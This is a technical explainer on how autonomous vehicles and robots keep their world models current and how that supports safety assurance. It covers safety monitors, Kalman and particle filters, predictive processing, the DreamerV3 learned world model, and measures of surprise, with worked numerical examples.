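# Assurance of world-model updating in autonomous systems under surprise

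## What is a world model, and why does safety depend on it?

A world model is an autonomous system's internal representation of its surroundings and how they change, which it uses to choose its actions. An autonomous system is a machine that makes decisions without a person approving each one, such as a self-driving car, drone or mobile robot. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites an early statement of this idea, Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." For a simple controller, the model may be a few differential equations that engineers use during design, and the finished device contains only the resulting control law. A self-driving car needs more, because its designers cannot know in advance where pedestrians will be. It has to build most of its model on the road, from its sensors, and keep correcting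 it.

Bloomfield and Rushby's longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), divides a world model into a local model and a domain model. The local model records the current road layout, the signals, where other road users are and what they seem about to do. The domain model holds the rules by which those things move, such as the physics of braking, tyre friction and human reaction times. Either can be wrong while the other is right. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its domain model uses a braking deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. The predicted stopping distance is about 14 metres. If ice limits the deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, the car will need nearly 100 metres to stop, even if the local model has placed a pedestrian ahead accurately.

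### Perception and action

*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) divides the work of an autonomous system into perception and action. Perception turns sensor readings into a world model, which action uses to plan and carry out movements towards a goal that people have set, such as a destination.

In a self-driving car, the world model resembles an annotated map and usually has several parts. One is a list of nearby objects, with the location, size, velocity, type and inferred intent of each. Another is an occupancy grid, a flat map divided into squares, each with a probability that something occupies it. The overlap between the two is useful because a mattress lying in the road, for example, may fit none of the object detector's types but can still fill squares of the grid.

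Jha and colleagues describe how an autonomous car typically builds its world model from camera images. An object detector, usually a neural network trained on a vast number of labelled images, identifies vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals. A tracker links each detection to the object's past movement and predicts its path, while a localizer works out where the car is. A fusion stage then places everything in one set of coordinates for the planner to use.

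An error at the start of this chain can pass through the rest of it without any later component malfunctioning. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle hidden from its sensors. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path. The planner, working as designed, selects that path, and a delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop.

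### Why the burden of proof falls on the model

*What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) defines safety assurance as building well-founded confidence that a system will be safe enough in its intended setting. Engineers set out the grounds for that confidence in an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports small claims and small claims support larger ones, up to a claim about the whole system. For example, the claim "this car does not hit pedestrians" might rest on the claim "the model contains every pedestrian within stopping distance", which in turn rests on test results. Engineers also need to state the intended setting. For vehicles, this is the operational design domain (ODD), the circumstances for which the designers built the system and in which they consider it safe, such as a freeway in daylight.

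Testing alone would take too long to show that a driverless car is safe enough. A system that has run for *n* hours without failure has, if nothing else is known about it, only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without one. Commercial aircraft must keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that supporting such a rate by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. They think it plausible that the public will hold driverless cars to a similar standard. Jha and colleagues cite studies, one of them from the RAND Corporation, that estimate cars would need from hundreds of millions to tens of billions of test miles.

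Aircraft makers avoid this problem because they understand their designs well enough to argue that few or no faults remain, and moderate testing adds to their existing confidence. No one can make that argument for a neural network, because training sets its weights by trial on examples, and no one can tell from the weights what it will do with a new image. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to see can make a classifier change its answer completely. Jha and colleagues treat these "adversarial examples" more as a symptom of general fragility than as a problem of sabotage, since there may be several images the network gets wrong near any image it classifies correctly. Some methods guarantee stability against small changes, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby they have not scaled up to the object detector of a self-driving car. Even with such a guarantee, a detector could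 give the same wrong answer for an image and all its slight variations.

The proposal of 2020 turns on the difference between making a plan and checking one. Finding a good route through traffic may take machine learning. Checking a finished plan is a narrower job: a program steps the plan forward against the model and looks for a violation, such as an overlap between the car's path and a place where a pedestrian could be. Engineers can write that program by conventional methods and assure it by conventional means. The other road users' choices are unknown, so the checker has to allow for all of them. Jha and colleagues point to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Mobileye, under which the car must not be the cause of an accident whatever other vehicles do. (That is a weaker promise than no accidents, and an assurance case has to say which of the two it makes.)

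These checks test a plan against the model, so even a sound check shows that the plan is safe on the road only if the model is good enough. Known methods can make the check sound, but the quality of the model still has to be shown, which is why Jha and colleagues call their approach "model-centered assurance". The local model's quality is harder to show, because people can write the domain model for a checker by hand, while machine learning has to fill in what is on the road today.

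### Two kinds of monitor

A component that does this checking is called a monitor, though some engineers call it a guard, shield or safety bag. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes it as a simpler system that detects when the main one is close to an unsafe condition and acts accordingly. A monitor concentrates trust in a small part of the system, so the large, complex part may fail now and then, provided that the monitor catches the failure. The difficulty is deciding where the monitor should get its own picture of the world.

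An independent monitor has its own sensing and makes little use of the main system's plans. Automatic emergency braking, for example, uses a radar and a few control laws to brake when something ahead is too close. When the safety rule is simple, such a monitor can ensure safety on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. Conventional navigation can detect when it has left and conventional guidance can bring it back, so the aircraft's learned components need no assurance for this rule.

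Emergency braking works less well on city streets. It does nothing to prevent many kinds of collision, it acts late and harshly, and a hard stop can cause a crash from behind. A monitor can also work against a sensible plan. Jha and colleagues imagine a car that moves over to give a cyclist room, and a lane-keeping monitor that steers it back towards the cyclist. They still want independent monitors for last-second protection and for checking that the car is within its ODD, but they prefer the other kind of monitor for overall assurance.

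An integrated monitor examines the main system's plan several time steps ahead, so it needs a model about as detailed as the planner's. If conventional software builds this model, it will be less accurate than the learned one and will raise false alarms. If it were just as accurate, the main system could have used it and avoided machine learning altogether. If a second learned perception system builds the model, the original problem returns, in a component that has probably received less money and testing than the first. Jha and colleagues therefore let the monitor use the main system's model, or a variant built from much the same sensors and software, and focus on making that model trustworthy.

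The drawback is that when perception misses a pedestrian, she is also missing from the monitor's model, so the monitor will approve a plan that runs her over. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that when one network both predicts and evaluates, shared representations and data create common-mode failure, in which a single fault defeats both functions at once.

Rushby is more guarded about this choice in his later work. In the 2024 report, he and Bloomfield grant that engineers can verify a monitor of this kind as a piece of software, but deny that they can assure it, because its model comes from unassured perception. They rely on a conventional emergency system for the final guarantee and use the more sophisticated monitor to make emergencies rare. The shorter paper gives the example of a cardboard box in the road. The main system recognises the box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency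 system, which detects only an obstruction, would brake hard. An intermediate safety system, having detected an unidentified obstruction earlier, could have moved the car into another lane. The robotaxi operator Waymo (2026) describes a separate onboard layer, also AI-based, that monitors every trajectory its driving system proposes. By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, such a layer may well make the car safer, but it cannot supply the conventional assurance that Jha and colleagues had in mind for the checking software.

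### Safely approximate models

How good does the model have to be? Perfect accuracy is out of reach, and Jha and colleagues do not ask for it. They ask that any action which the model shows to be safe should be safe in fact. Write *M* for the model and *W* for the world. Then *M* is safely approximate if, for every plan *a* that the system could choose,

*a* is safe in *M* ⇒ *a* is safe in *W*.

The condition requires that every plan that would do harm in the world already look harmful in the model. Some plans that are safe in the world may also look unsafe in the model.

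An autonomous car is approaching a delivery van parked at the kerb, and a pedestrian is about to step out from in front of the van. If the car's occupancy grid makes the van half a metre too wide on the side towards the traffic, the gap looks too narrow, so the car waits, or swings out further when the next lane is clear. This error delays the car by a few seconds. If the grid has the van exactly right but leaves the pedestrian's square empty, driving past at full speed wrongly appears safe. The second grid might well score better by most measures of accuracy, because it gets a large object right and misses only a small one.

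The same error can make a world model too cautious in one place and dangerous in another. Jha and colleagues mention a sensor fault that shifts objects ten feet to the left. The model then blocks free space to the left of each object and shows free space where the object really stands. Whether the model is safely approximate therefore depends on all the plans open to the car, and an engineer cannot establish it by showing that errors are small on average.

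The definition also has a trivial solution, which is to mark every square of the grid as occupied. No plan is safe in such a model, so none can violate the condition. But a moving car has to follow some plan, and even braking is a plan with its own risks. A useful model must be cautious enough to rule out dangerous plans and accurate enough to allow some safe ones. Jha and colleagues say little about where that balance lies.

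### A model in human terms

A neural network left to find its own encoding will compress a scene into a latent state, a list of numbers that is useful for prediction but has no obvious translation into objects or plain English. Jha and colleagues accept that an autonomous system could run on such a model if nobody had to monitor it. But a monitor has to enforce requirements that people write in everyday words, such as "don't hit a pedestrian", and it cannot check a plan against that rule unless something in the model corresponds to a pedestrian. Jha and colleagues call a model whose elements correspond to such things "naturalistic".

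Much of the field has since moved in the opposite direction, towards latent models. Wang and colleagues explain that a compressed state may omit or blur information about a hazard, and that an auditor will have trouble finding out whether it has. Training for a task makes this worse, because two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. Some developers use both latent and explicit representations. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that passes learned encodings between its components but also produces explicit objects, semantic attributes and elements of the road network, partly for safety validation while driving. This is a company's account of its own design, so it is better evidence that the 2020 requirement can be met in practice than that the resulting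 checks are adequate.

A model expressed in human terms can be checked, but it may still be incomplete. An object list can omit a pedestrian as easily as a latent state can. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that no later stage can repair such an omission, and that better-calibrated probabilities will not recover a hazard the model does not represent. In their view, any conclusion about safety depends on assumptions about the dynamics, the estimate of the present situation and the operating conditions, and the system has to keep checking those assumptions as it runs.

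Jha and colleagues propose that the car use its model to predict what each sensor will report next, correct the model by the error, and treat a large error, called a surprise, as a sign that a sensor, the model or the world has departed from what was expected. Whether this method can support a safety claim depends on three questions that the definition of a good model leaves open. Can a model be dangerously wrong while its predictions are still correct? When the predictions do fail, will the car detect it in time, without stopping for every shadow? What can the car safely do at 100 km/h while it is still working out which part of its model to replace?

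## How does a system keep its world model current?

An autonomous system usually keeps its world model current with a Bayesian filter, which repeatedly predicts the state of the world and corrects the prediction with each new observation. The state is the set of quantities the model estimates at one moment, such as the distance and speed of the car ahead. Särkkä and Svensson, in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (2023), trace the Bayesian theory to Ruslan Stratonovich's work in the 1950s and 1960s. The version engineers know best is Rudolf Kálmán's, published in 1960. The update loop that Jha and colleagues propose extends the same cycle to richer models, but its strengths and blind spots are easiest to see in the older method.

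### Predicting and correcting

A Bayesian filter needs two probability models. The transition model, p(xₖ | xₖ₋₁), gives the probability of each state xₖ at time step *k* given the previous state xₖ₋₁. For the car ahead, it might assign most of the probability to the car keeping its last speed and some to braking or accelerating. The observation model, p(yₖ | xₖ), gives the probability of each sensor reading yₖ given the state xₖ. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the transition model is part of the domain model, and the estimated state is part of the local model.

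Before a new reading arrives, the filter works out a prediction from everything it has received so far:

p(xₖ | y₁,…,yₖ₋₁) = ∫ p(xₖ | xₖ₋₁) p(xₖ₋₁ | y₁,…,yₖ₋₁) dxₖ₋₁

The integral runs over every state the world may have been in a moment ago, follows each one forward, and weights the result by how probable that earlier state was. When the reading comes in, Bayes' rule corrects the prediction:

p(xₖ | y₁,…,yₖ) = p(yₖ | xₖ) p(xₖ | y₁,…,yₖ₋₁) / Zₖ

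The divisor Zₖ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is also the probability that the two models together assigned to this reading before it arrived.

Suppose one square of an occupancy grid had a 20% chance of being occupied after the last camera frame. If an occupied square stays occupied until the next frame with probability 0.9, and an empty one fills with probability 0.05, the predicted chance of occupation is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. Suppose also that the detector reports something in the square 80% of the time when the square is occupied and 10% of the time when it is empty. If the detector reports something in the next frame, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 0.176 / 0.254, or about 69%, where the denominator is Zₖ. If it reports nothing, the chance falls to about 6%.

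The filter uses only its last distribution and the newest reading, so the work per step stays constant. If the car instead applied Bayes' rule to its whole history of readings at every step, the calculation would grow with each new reading until the computer could not keep up.

The filter can discard old readings only if two assumptions hold. The first, the Markov property, is that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. A pedestrian who glanced over her shoulder two seconds ago may be more likely to cross, but the filter loses that information unless the state includes a variable such as her intention to cross. The second is that, given the state, the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in earlier readings. A misaligned radar violates this assumption because the same error recurs in every frame and the filter treats each repetition as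 new evidence.

The usual way to correct for a sensor's unknown offset is to add the offset to the state and estimate it along with everything else. In an example from Särkkä and Svensson, a system measures position and velocity, and the velocity readings contain a slowly drifting offset. The filter can estimate the offset because successive positions show how fast the object is really moving. This method fails with a single distance sensor and nothing to compare it with, because a gap of 40 m with an offset of 1 m gives the same readings as a gap of 41 m with no offset.

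### One distance, two readings

When both models are linear and all the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve, the prediction integral has an exact solution. The result is the Kalman filter, which describes the whole distribution by a mean *m* and a variance *P*. For a single quantity that the sensor measures directly, the equations are short:

- Prediction: m⁻ = mₖ₋₁ + a and P⁻ = Pₖ₋₁ + Q
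- Prediction error: v = y − m⁻, with expected variance S = P⁻ + R
- Gain: K = P⁻ / S
- Correction: m = m⁻ + K v and P = P⁻ − K² S

The minus sign marks a value from before the new reading. The motion model supplies *a*, the predicted change, and *Q*, the variance of the motion it cannot predict. *R* is the variance of the sensor's noise. The gain *K* is the fraction of the prediction error that the filter adds to its estimate, and it is large when the prediction is uncertain and the sensor is precise.

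Suppose a car estimates the gap to the car ahead at 41 m, with a variance of 0.75 square metres. The gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the next reading comes a tenth of a second later, and *Q* is 0.25. The filter therefore predicts 40 m with a variance of 1. The sensor's variance is 3, so *S* is 4 and the gain is 0.25. If the sensor reports 41 m, the prediction error is 1 m, and the filter moves its estimate by a quarter of that, to 40.25 m. If the sensor reports 50 m, the error is 10 m and the new estimate is 42.5 m. The new variance is 1 − 0.25² × 4 = 0.75 in both cases, so the larger error does not increase the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty.

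This is because the formula for *P* does not include *y*. Gustafsson and Hendeby note in *Kalman Filter Properties* that measurements affect only the estimate and never its variance, so engineers can compute the variances in advance. The same formula can be written as 1/P = 1/P⁻ + 1/R, which here gives 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. How much a reading narrows the estimate depends on the sensor's assumed precision, not on the reading's value. In this example, the variance returns to 0.75 after every reading because adding *Q* brings it back to 1 each time. Särkkä and Svensson call this the steady state, and a Kalman filter approaches it when its models do not change over time.

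Neither the motion model nor the sensor model allows for a reflection from a road sign, a broken sensor or a reading that belongs to another car. Under these models, a 10 m error can only be a chance combination of unexpected motion and ordinary sensor noise. The most probable combination splits the error in proportion to the two variances, with 2.5 m from motion and 7.5 m from noise. Bayes' rule updates the estimate of the state but takes the models as given, so a reading that should cast doubt on the models cannot widen the estimate.

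The compromise estimate of 42.5 m may fit neither likely explanation. It is nearly three of its own standard deviations too high if the sensor glitched and the gap is 40 m, and more than eight too low if the gap is 50 m. An equally surprising reading of 30 m is more dangerous, because the filter moves only to 37.5 m and, if the reading was right, the car ahead is 7.5 m closer than the model shows. Each further correct reading removes a quarter of the remaining error, so it takes seven more readings, or 0.7 seconds, to bring the error down to about 1 m. Throughout that time, the filter still reports a standard deviation of about 0.87 m.

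To detect the problem, an engineer can add a test that compares the actual prediction errors with the standard deviation the filter already expects, which is 2 m when *S* is 4. Changing the noise model also helps. *Robust Filtering of State-space Models* contrasts Gaussian noise with other kinds, for which the variance after an update should in general depend on the readings. Methods such as the one in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (2024) use this dependence to give outliers less weight.

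Even with ordinary readings, the reported variance is reliable only if *Q* and *R* are accurate. Suppose the sensor's true variance is 12, perhaps because of rain, while the filter still uses 3. The estimate after one correction then has a true variance of 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 12, or about 1.3, but the filter reports 0.75. The filter is guaranteed to have the smallest expected squared error of any linear unbiased method, even if the noise is not Gaussian, but only when the model is linear and the filter uses the right variances.

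Tracking a car takes at least four numbers, two for its position and two for its velocity. The equations keep the same form, with matrices in place of single numbers, and the matrix that replaces *P* also records how errors in one quantity correlate with errors in another. These correlations let a filter that receives only positions estimate speed. If the car is further along the road than predicted, it was probably going faster than estimated, so the filter raises its estimates of both position and speed. In a simulation of such a car by Särkkä and Svensson, the position readings had a root-mean-square error of 0.77, and the filter's estimates had an error of 0.43. The simulated car and sensor behaved exactly as the filter assumed, so this improvement is what a filter can achieve when its models are right.

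### When one bell curve is not enough

Many sensors report angles, and turning cars do not move in straight lines, so the models are often nonlinear. The extended Kalman filter handles this by replacing each curve with a straight line near the current estimate. However, it still describes the state with a single bell curve, which cannot represent two distinct possibilities. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may step out or stay where she is. The average of these outcomes places her one pace into the road, which may be less likely than either.

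A particle filter represents the distribution with many samples, called particles, each of which is a complete guess at the state. To predict, it moves every particle through the transition model with its own random draw of noise, so that in some particles the pedestrian steps out and in others she waits. To correct, it weights each particle by the probability of the actual reading given that particle's state, then copies the particles with high weights and drops those with low weights. The particles can represent a distribution of any shape, but the correction step can only select from existing particles. If the pedestrian starts to run and no particle has her running, every particle fits the reading badly. The filter still rescales the weights to add up to one, so the least bad guess can end up with most of the weight.

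Another method keeps a few candidate models. Jha and colleagues describe a detected object that could be a bicycle or a pedestrian. Bicycles generally go with the traffic and pedestrians go across it, so the two models predict different positions in the next frame, and the car favours the one with the smaller prediction error. In a Bayesian version, each candidate runs its own filter, and the system multiplies the candidate's probability by that filter's Zₖ at every step. If the new position was twenty times as probable for a pedestrian as for a bicycle, even odds become twenty to one in favour of the pedestrian. But if the object is a rubbish bin rolling in the wind, the system will still favour one of the two. As with particles, the comparison only ranks the candidates, so the system also has to check the size of the best one's error to tell whether it fits well.

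All of this assumes that the car matches each reading to the right object. A camera frame may contain a dozen cars, and the detections are not labeled by object. The object tracker predicts where each known object should appear and pairs each detection with a prediction, usually a nearby one. A wrong pairing corrupts the update even if every reading is accurate. For instance, the 50 m reading in the example might be a good measurement of a car in the next lane.

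Trackers must also handle detections that come from no object, which engineers call clutter. Särkkä and Svensson give a model in which a reading comes from the object with some fixed probability and is otherwise equally likely to fall anywhere in the sensor's range. They also set an exercise in which the chance of clutter depends on whether the last reading was clutter. The second version is closer to a sensor fault, because faults tend to last for more than one frame.

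### Predictive processing

A conventional perception system works from the bottom up, with a detector that infers the cause of each camera image from scratch. Jha and colleagues object that this requires inferring causes from effects, although many different scenes can produce the same image. Their alternative is predictive processing, which works from causes to effects. The world model sends its prediction for each sensor down to the software that interprets that sensor, and the software returns only the prediction error.

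They illustrate this with lane markings. A bottom-up algorithm searches every frame for roughly straight painted lines and may miss one that is worn or hidden. With predictive processing, the model projects the lanes forward in time and the algorithm searches where they should be. This takes less computation and can find fainter markings. If the algorithm finds the lane a few centimetres from its predicted position, it needs to send back only that difference.

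The idea has a longer history outside robotics. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Predictive Coding*, describe its use in video transmission, where a sender saves bandwidth by transmitting only what the receiver could not have predicted from earlier frames. Neuroscientists applied it to the retina in 1982 and later to the whole cortex. In the best-known version, by Rao and Ballard in 1999, higher layers of the brain send predictions down and lower layers send prediction errors up. Jha and colleagues are encouraged by the architecture's resemblance to human perception. The resemblance makes the architecture more plausible as a way to perceive, but it does little to support a safety argument, because people misperceive things too.

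A designer has to choose what the model should predict, such as raw pixels or something more processed like "a car, 40 m ahead, in this lane". Jha and colleagues leave the choice to experiment but expect the level of an object detector's output to be suitable. The review by Millidge and colleagues gives some support for this. A model that has to predict raw data can use much of its capacity on irrelevant detail. It can also predict well for the wrong reason. PredNet, a predictive network that its developers tested on video from a car-mounted camera, has drawn the criticism that it may only be extrapolating how patches of the image move. If so, its pixel errors could be small even though it had no useful representation of the cars.

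Sources disagree on how close predictive processing is to a Kalman filter. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) describes a network whose equations are those of a Kalman filter, with a gain that weights the error. *Bio-Inspired Artificial Neural Networks based on Predictive Coding* (2025) goes further and calls predictive coding over time equivalent to Bayesian filtering. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) rejects equivalence because predictive coding and Kalman filtering have the same objective but reach it by different methods.

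The distance example shows the difference. With a prediction of 40 m and a reading of 41 m, the most probable gap *x* is the one that minimises

(x − 40)² / 1 + (41 − x)² / 3

Each term is a squared error divided by its variance. The Kalman filter uses the gain to calculate the answer, 40.25 m, directly. Predictive coding starts at 40 m and moves downhill in small steps, for example to 40.17, 40.22 and 40.24 m. A linear problem has only one lowest point, so predictive coding reaches it quickly. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* reports a location-tracking test in which predictive coding performed comparably to the Kalman filter after very few steps. Predictive coding also works when the models are nonlinear and no formula for the gain exists, but it may then stop at a solution that is only locally the best.

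The two differ more in how they treat uncertainty. The version that Millidge and colleagues derive carries forward the last estimate without its variance and weights the prediction by the motion noise alone. In the example, it would use a prediction variance of 0.25 where the Kalman filter uses 1. The effective gain would fall from 0.25 to about 0.08, so the system would respond to new readings much more slowly than it should. A designer can supply the missing variance, but has to calculate it some other way.

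The likeness weakens further when the model contains categories as well as quantities. Jha and colleagues present predictive processing as Kalman filtering extended to an object's type and intent. An error of 1 m has a size and a direction, so a filter can add a quarter of it to the estimate, but there is no obvious way to move a quarter of the way from "van" to "bicycle". A car can keep a probability for each type and update it by Bayes' rule, as with the occupied square. The result then depends on how often the detector mistakes vans for bicycles, and that rate may vary with the light, the angle and what is painted on the van. Jha and colleagues offer no case study and refer to other fields for the mathematics. Those fields support the loop better for continuous quantities than for types and intentions.

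Sending predictions down to the sensors also creates a risk of counting the prediction twice, which the basic Kalman filter avoids. In one variant, the model sends a prior distribution to the vision system, which returns a posterior distribution that already combines the prediction with the image. This works if the posterior replaces the prior. Suppose an engineer instead treats the posterior as a new, independent measurement. For the reading of 50 m, the vision system returns 42.5 m with a variance of 0.75. The filter compares this with its prediction of 40 m and finds an error of only 2.5 m, with an expected standard deviation of about 1.3 m. The error has shrunk from five standard deviations to less than two, and the filter lowers its reported variance to 0.43 because it has counted the prediction twice. The prediction error is useful as a warning only if it comes from a reading that the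 prediction has not already altered.

### The same cycle in a learned model

In the filters described so far, people choose the quantities in the state and write at least the outline of the two models. A learned world model gets both from training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, a program that used the same settings to learn more than 150 tasks, from simulated robot control to collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats it as representative of its kind.

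Its world model is a recurrent state-space model. The state has two parts. One, hₜ, is a list of numbers that works as a memory and carries information from step to step. The other, zₜ, is a set of categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of values, like the answers on a multiple-choice sheet. If yₜ is the observation and aₜ₋₁ the last action, one cycle runs as follows:

- The sequence model updates the memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
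- The dynamics predictor forecasts the categorical part before the observation: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- The encoder sets it in the light of the observation: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, yₜ)

Other networks use the state to predict the reward, whether the episode will continue, and the observation itself. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) calls the dynamics predictor's output the prior and the encoder's output the posterior, the Bayesian terms for a distribution before and after the evidence. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, call the encoder the "representation model" and measure surprise as the divergence between its distribution and the predictor's.

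| Part of the cycle | Kalman filter in the distance example | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| State | Gap in metres, with a variance | Memory hₜ and categorical variables zₜ |
| Prediction | Motion equation | Sequence model and dynamics predictor |
| Correction | Adds the gain times the error | Encoder produces the new distribution directly |
| Weight of the reading | K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R) | Implicit in the trained network |
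| Noise terms | *Q* and *R*, in square metres | None in physical units |

DreamerV3 differs most from a filter in the correction step. A Bayesian filter multiplies the prediction by the probability of the reading, so the posterior follows from the two models. DreamerV3's encoder is a neural network that outputs a distribution based on the memory and the observation. Training encourages that distribution to behave like a posterior, but nothing enforces Bayes' rule when the system is running. One possible advantage is that the encoder can output a broader distribution after a strange observation, which a Kalman filter cannot do. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does so for an observation unlike any in its training.

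Training in DreamerV3 also pulls the two sides of the comparison towards each other. One part of the training objective adjusts the dynamics predictor to match the encoder. Another part, with a tenth of the weight, adjusts the encoder so that its output is easier to predict. To keep the model from making its state trivially predictable by leaving out information about the observation, Hafner and colleagues switch both parts off when the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) and require the state to reconstruct the observation. The observed state in DreamerV3 is still partly shaped by the pressure to be predictable, whereas the reading in a Kalman filter comes from outside and is not influenced by the model.

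An old weakness of Bayesian updating is that once a filter gives a state zero probability, no reading can bring that state back. Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into the outputs of both the predictor and the encoder, so every value keeps some probability. They did this to prevent sudden spikes in the training objective, and it gives no assurance that the small probabilities are correct.

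An engineer cannot check the parts of DreamerV3 separately, as she can with *R* and *Q*. To test whether *R* is 3, she can park a car at a surveyed distance of 40 m, record a thousand readings and calculate their variance. She can repeat this in rain and at night, and she can estimate *Q* from recordings of how cars brake. DreamerV3 has no corresponding number. If one of its categorical variables has a value with probability 0.9, no measurement on a test track can show that it should have been 0.6, because nothing on the track corresponds to that variable. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the Dreamer line used Gaussian latent variables until its second version, which adopted categorical ones to improve performance on Atari games. The change probably did little to make the model harder to check, since a variance is also hard to check when nobody can say what quantity it belongs to.

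DreamerV3 still allows a partial check, because its decoder turns the latent state back into an image, which people can compare with what the camera later records. Hafner and colleagues show forecasts of 45 frames from five initial images, for a maze and for a four-legged robot. Comparing images can expose gross errors, but the result is a difference in pixels, and an engineer would still have to work out whether it means a pedestrian is missing. MuDreamer removes reconstruction, so it doesn't allow this check.

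DreamerV3 also uses its model differently from the car in the 2020 proposal. It trains its action-choosing network on sequences that the world model generates. When acting, it draws each action from that network without planning ahead, and Zollicoffer and colleagues note that many of the learned predictors are then rarely used. A monitor therefore has no finished plan to inspect, and no prediction error unless someone adds a step that compares predictions with observations. The kind of monitor that Jha and colleagues want would have to run the world model forward itself and then find the pedestrian in the latent state.

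## What counts as a surprise, and how is it measured?

A system has to compare a prediction error with the noise its model predicts to tell whether the error is a surprise. A 10 m error is surprising from a sensor that is usually accurate to within 2 m, but not from one that is often off by 20 m. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) sets out 18 formulas from neuroscience, psychology and machine learning. Some measure how poorly a reading fits the prediction, some how much it changes the system's belief, and some how strongly it suggests an abrupt change in the world. The formulas can give conflicting results for the same reading, so an engineer who sets an alarm has to know what its formula measures.

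### Three measures of one reading

In the earlier example, the car predicts a gap of 40 m and expects its prediction error to have a variance *S* of 4, or a standard deviation of 2 m. The simplest measure divides the squared error by that variance:

d² = v² / S

This normalised squared error, d², is 0.25 for a reading of 41 m and 25 for a reading of 50 m. If the filter's models are right and the noise is Gaussian, d² follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so an engineer can look up the threshold it exceeds at any chosen rate. For one reading in a thousand, the threshold is 10.83. A test with that threshold flags errors above 6.6 m, so it accepts 41 m and flags 50 m. For a reading made up of several numbers, d² becomes vᵀS⁻¹v, where v is a vector and S is a matrix, and the threshold for the same rate is higher, at 13.82 for two numbers.

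Shannon surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reading. That probability is the divisor Zₖ in Bayes' rule, so a Bayesian filter has already calculated it. For the Kalman filter,

−ln p(y) = ½ ln(2πS) + d²/2

The result is about 1.74 nats for 41 m and 14.1 nats for 50 m. The first term contributes 1.61 nats to every result, and it depends on the unit of length. Switching from metres to centimetres raises both results by 4.6 nats, so a threshold in nats is meaningless until the unit is fixed. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, describe a variant that subtracts the Shannon surprise of the most probable reading. In a Kalman filter that reading is the prediction, so the variant reduces to d²/2, and their objection that finding the reading would take an all-knowing oracle does not apply.

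Bayesian surprise measures how far the reading moves the belief. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the updated belief from the prior one, which is the average, under the updated belief, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two. For a single number in a Kalman filter with gain *K*, it comes to

½ [K(d² − 1) − ln(1 − K)]

With a gain of 0.25, this is about 0.05 nats for 41 m and 3.14 nats for 50 m. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who developed the measure, also gave it a unit, the "wow". *Novelty or Surprise?* explains that one wow is a twofold change in the probability of a hypothesis, so the 50 m reading is about 4.5 wows. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the two beliefs in the opposite order, which gives 0.06 and 4.19 nats, so an engineer cannot copy a threshold from one convention to the other.

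*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits Shannon surprise into Bayesian surprise and a remainder, which measures how poorly the observation still fits after the update. For the 50 m reading, the Shannon surprise of 14.1 is the sum of a Bayesian surprise of 3.1 and a remainder of 11.0. The remainder is large because the filter treats 7.5 m of the 10 m error as sensor noise, so its updated estimate is still 7.5 m from the reading.

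When *K* and *S* are constant, all three measures rise and fall with d². A threshold of 10.83 for d² corresponds to 7.03 nats of Shannon surprise and 1.37 nats of Bayesian surprise, so alarms set at these values would flag the same readings. *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a robot's memory, where Shannon and Bayesian surprise carry the same information under a simple Gaussian model. The choice of measure matters once the system's confidence varies.

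### Where the measures part

The filters below differ only in how their uncertainty is split between the prediction and the sensor, except the last, which is set for much more noise.

| Filter | Prediction variance | Sensor variance | Reading | d² | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 3 | 41 m | 0.25 | 1.74 | 0.05 |
| Original example | 1 | 3 | 50 m | 25 | 14.1 | 3.14 |
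| Very sure of its prediction | 0.01 | 3.99 | 50 m | 25 | 14.1 | 0.03 |
| Unsure, with a precise sensor | 3.96 | 0.04 | 41 m | 0.25 | 1.74 | 1.93 |
| Very noisy sensor model | 1 | 399 | 50 m | 0.25 | 4.04 | 0.0003 |

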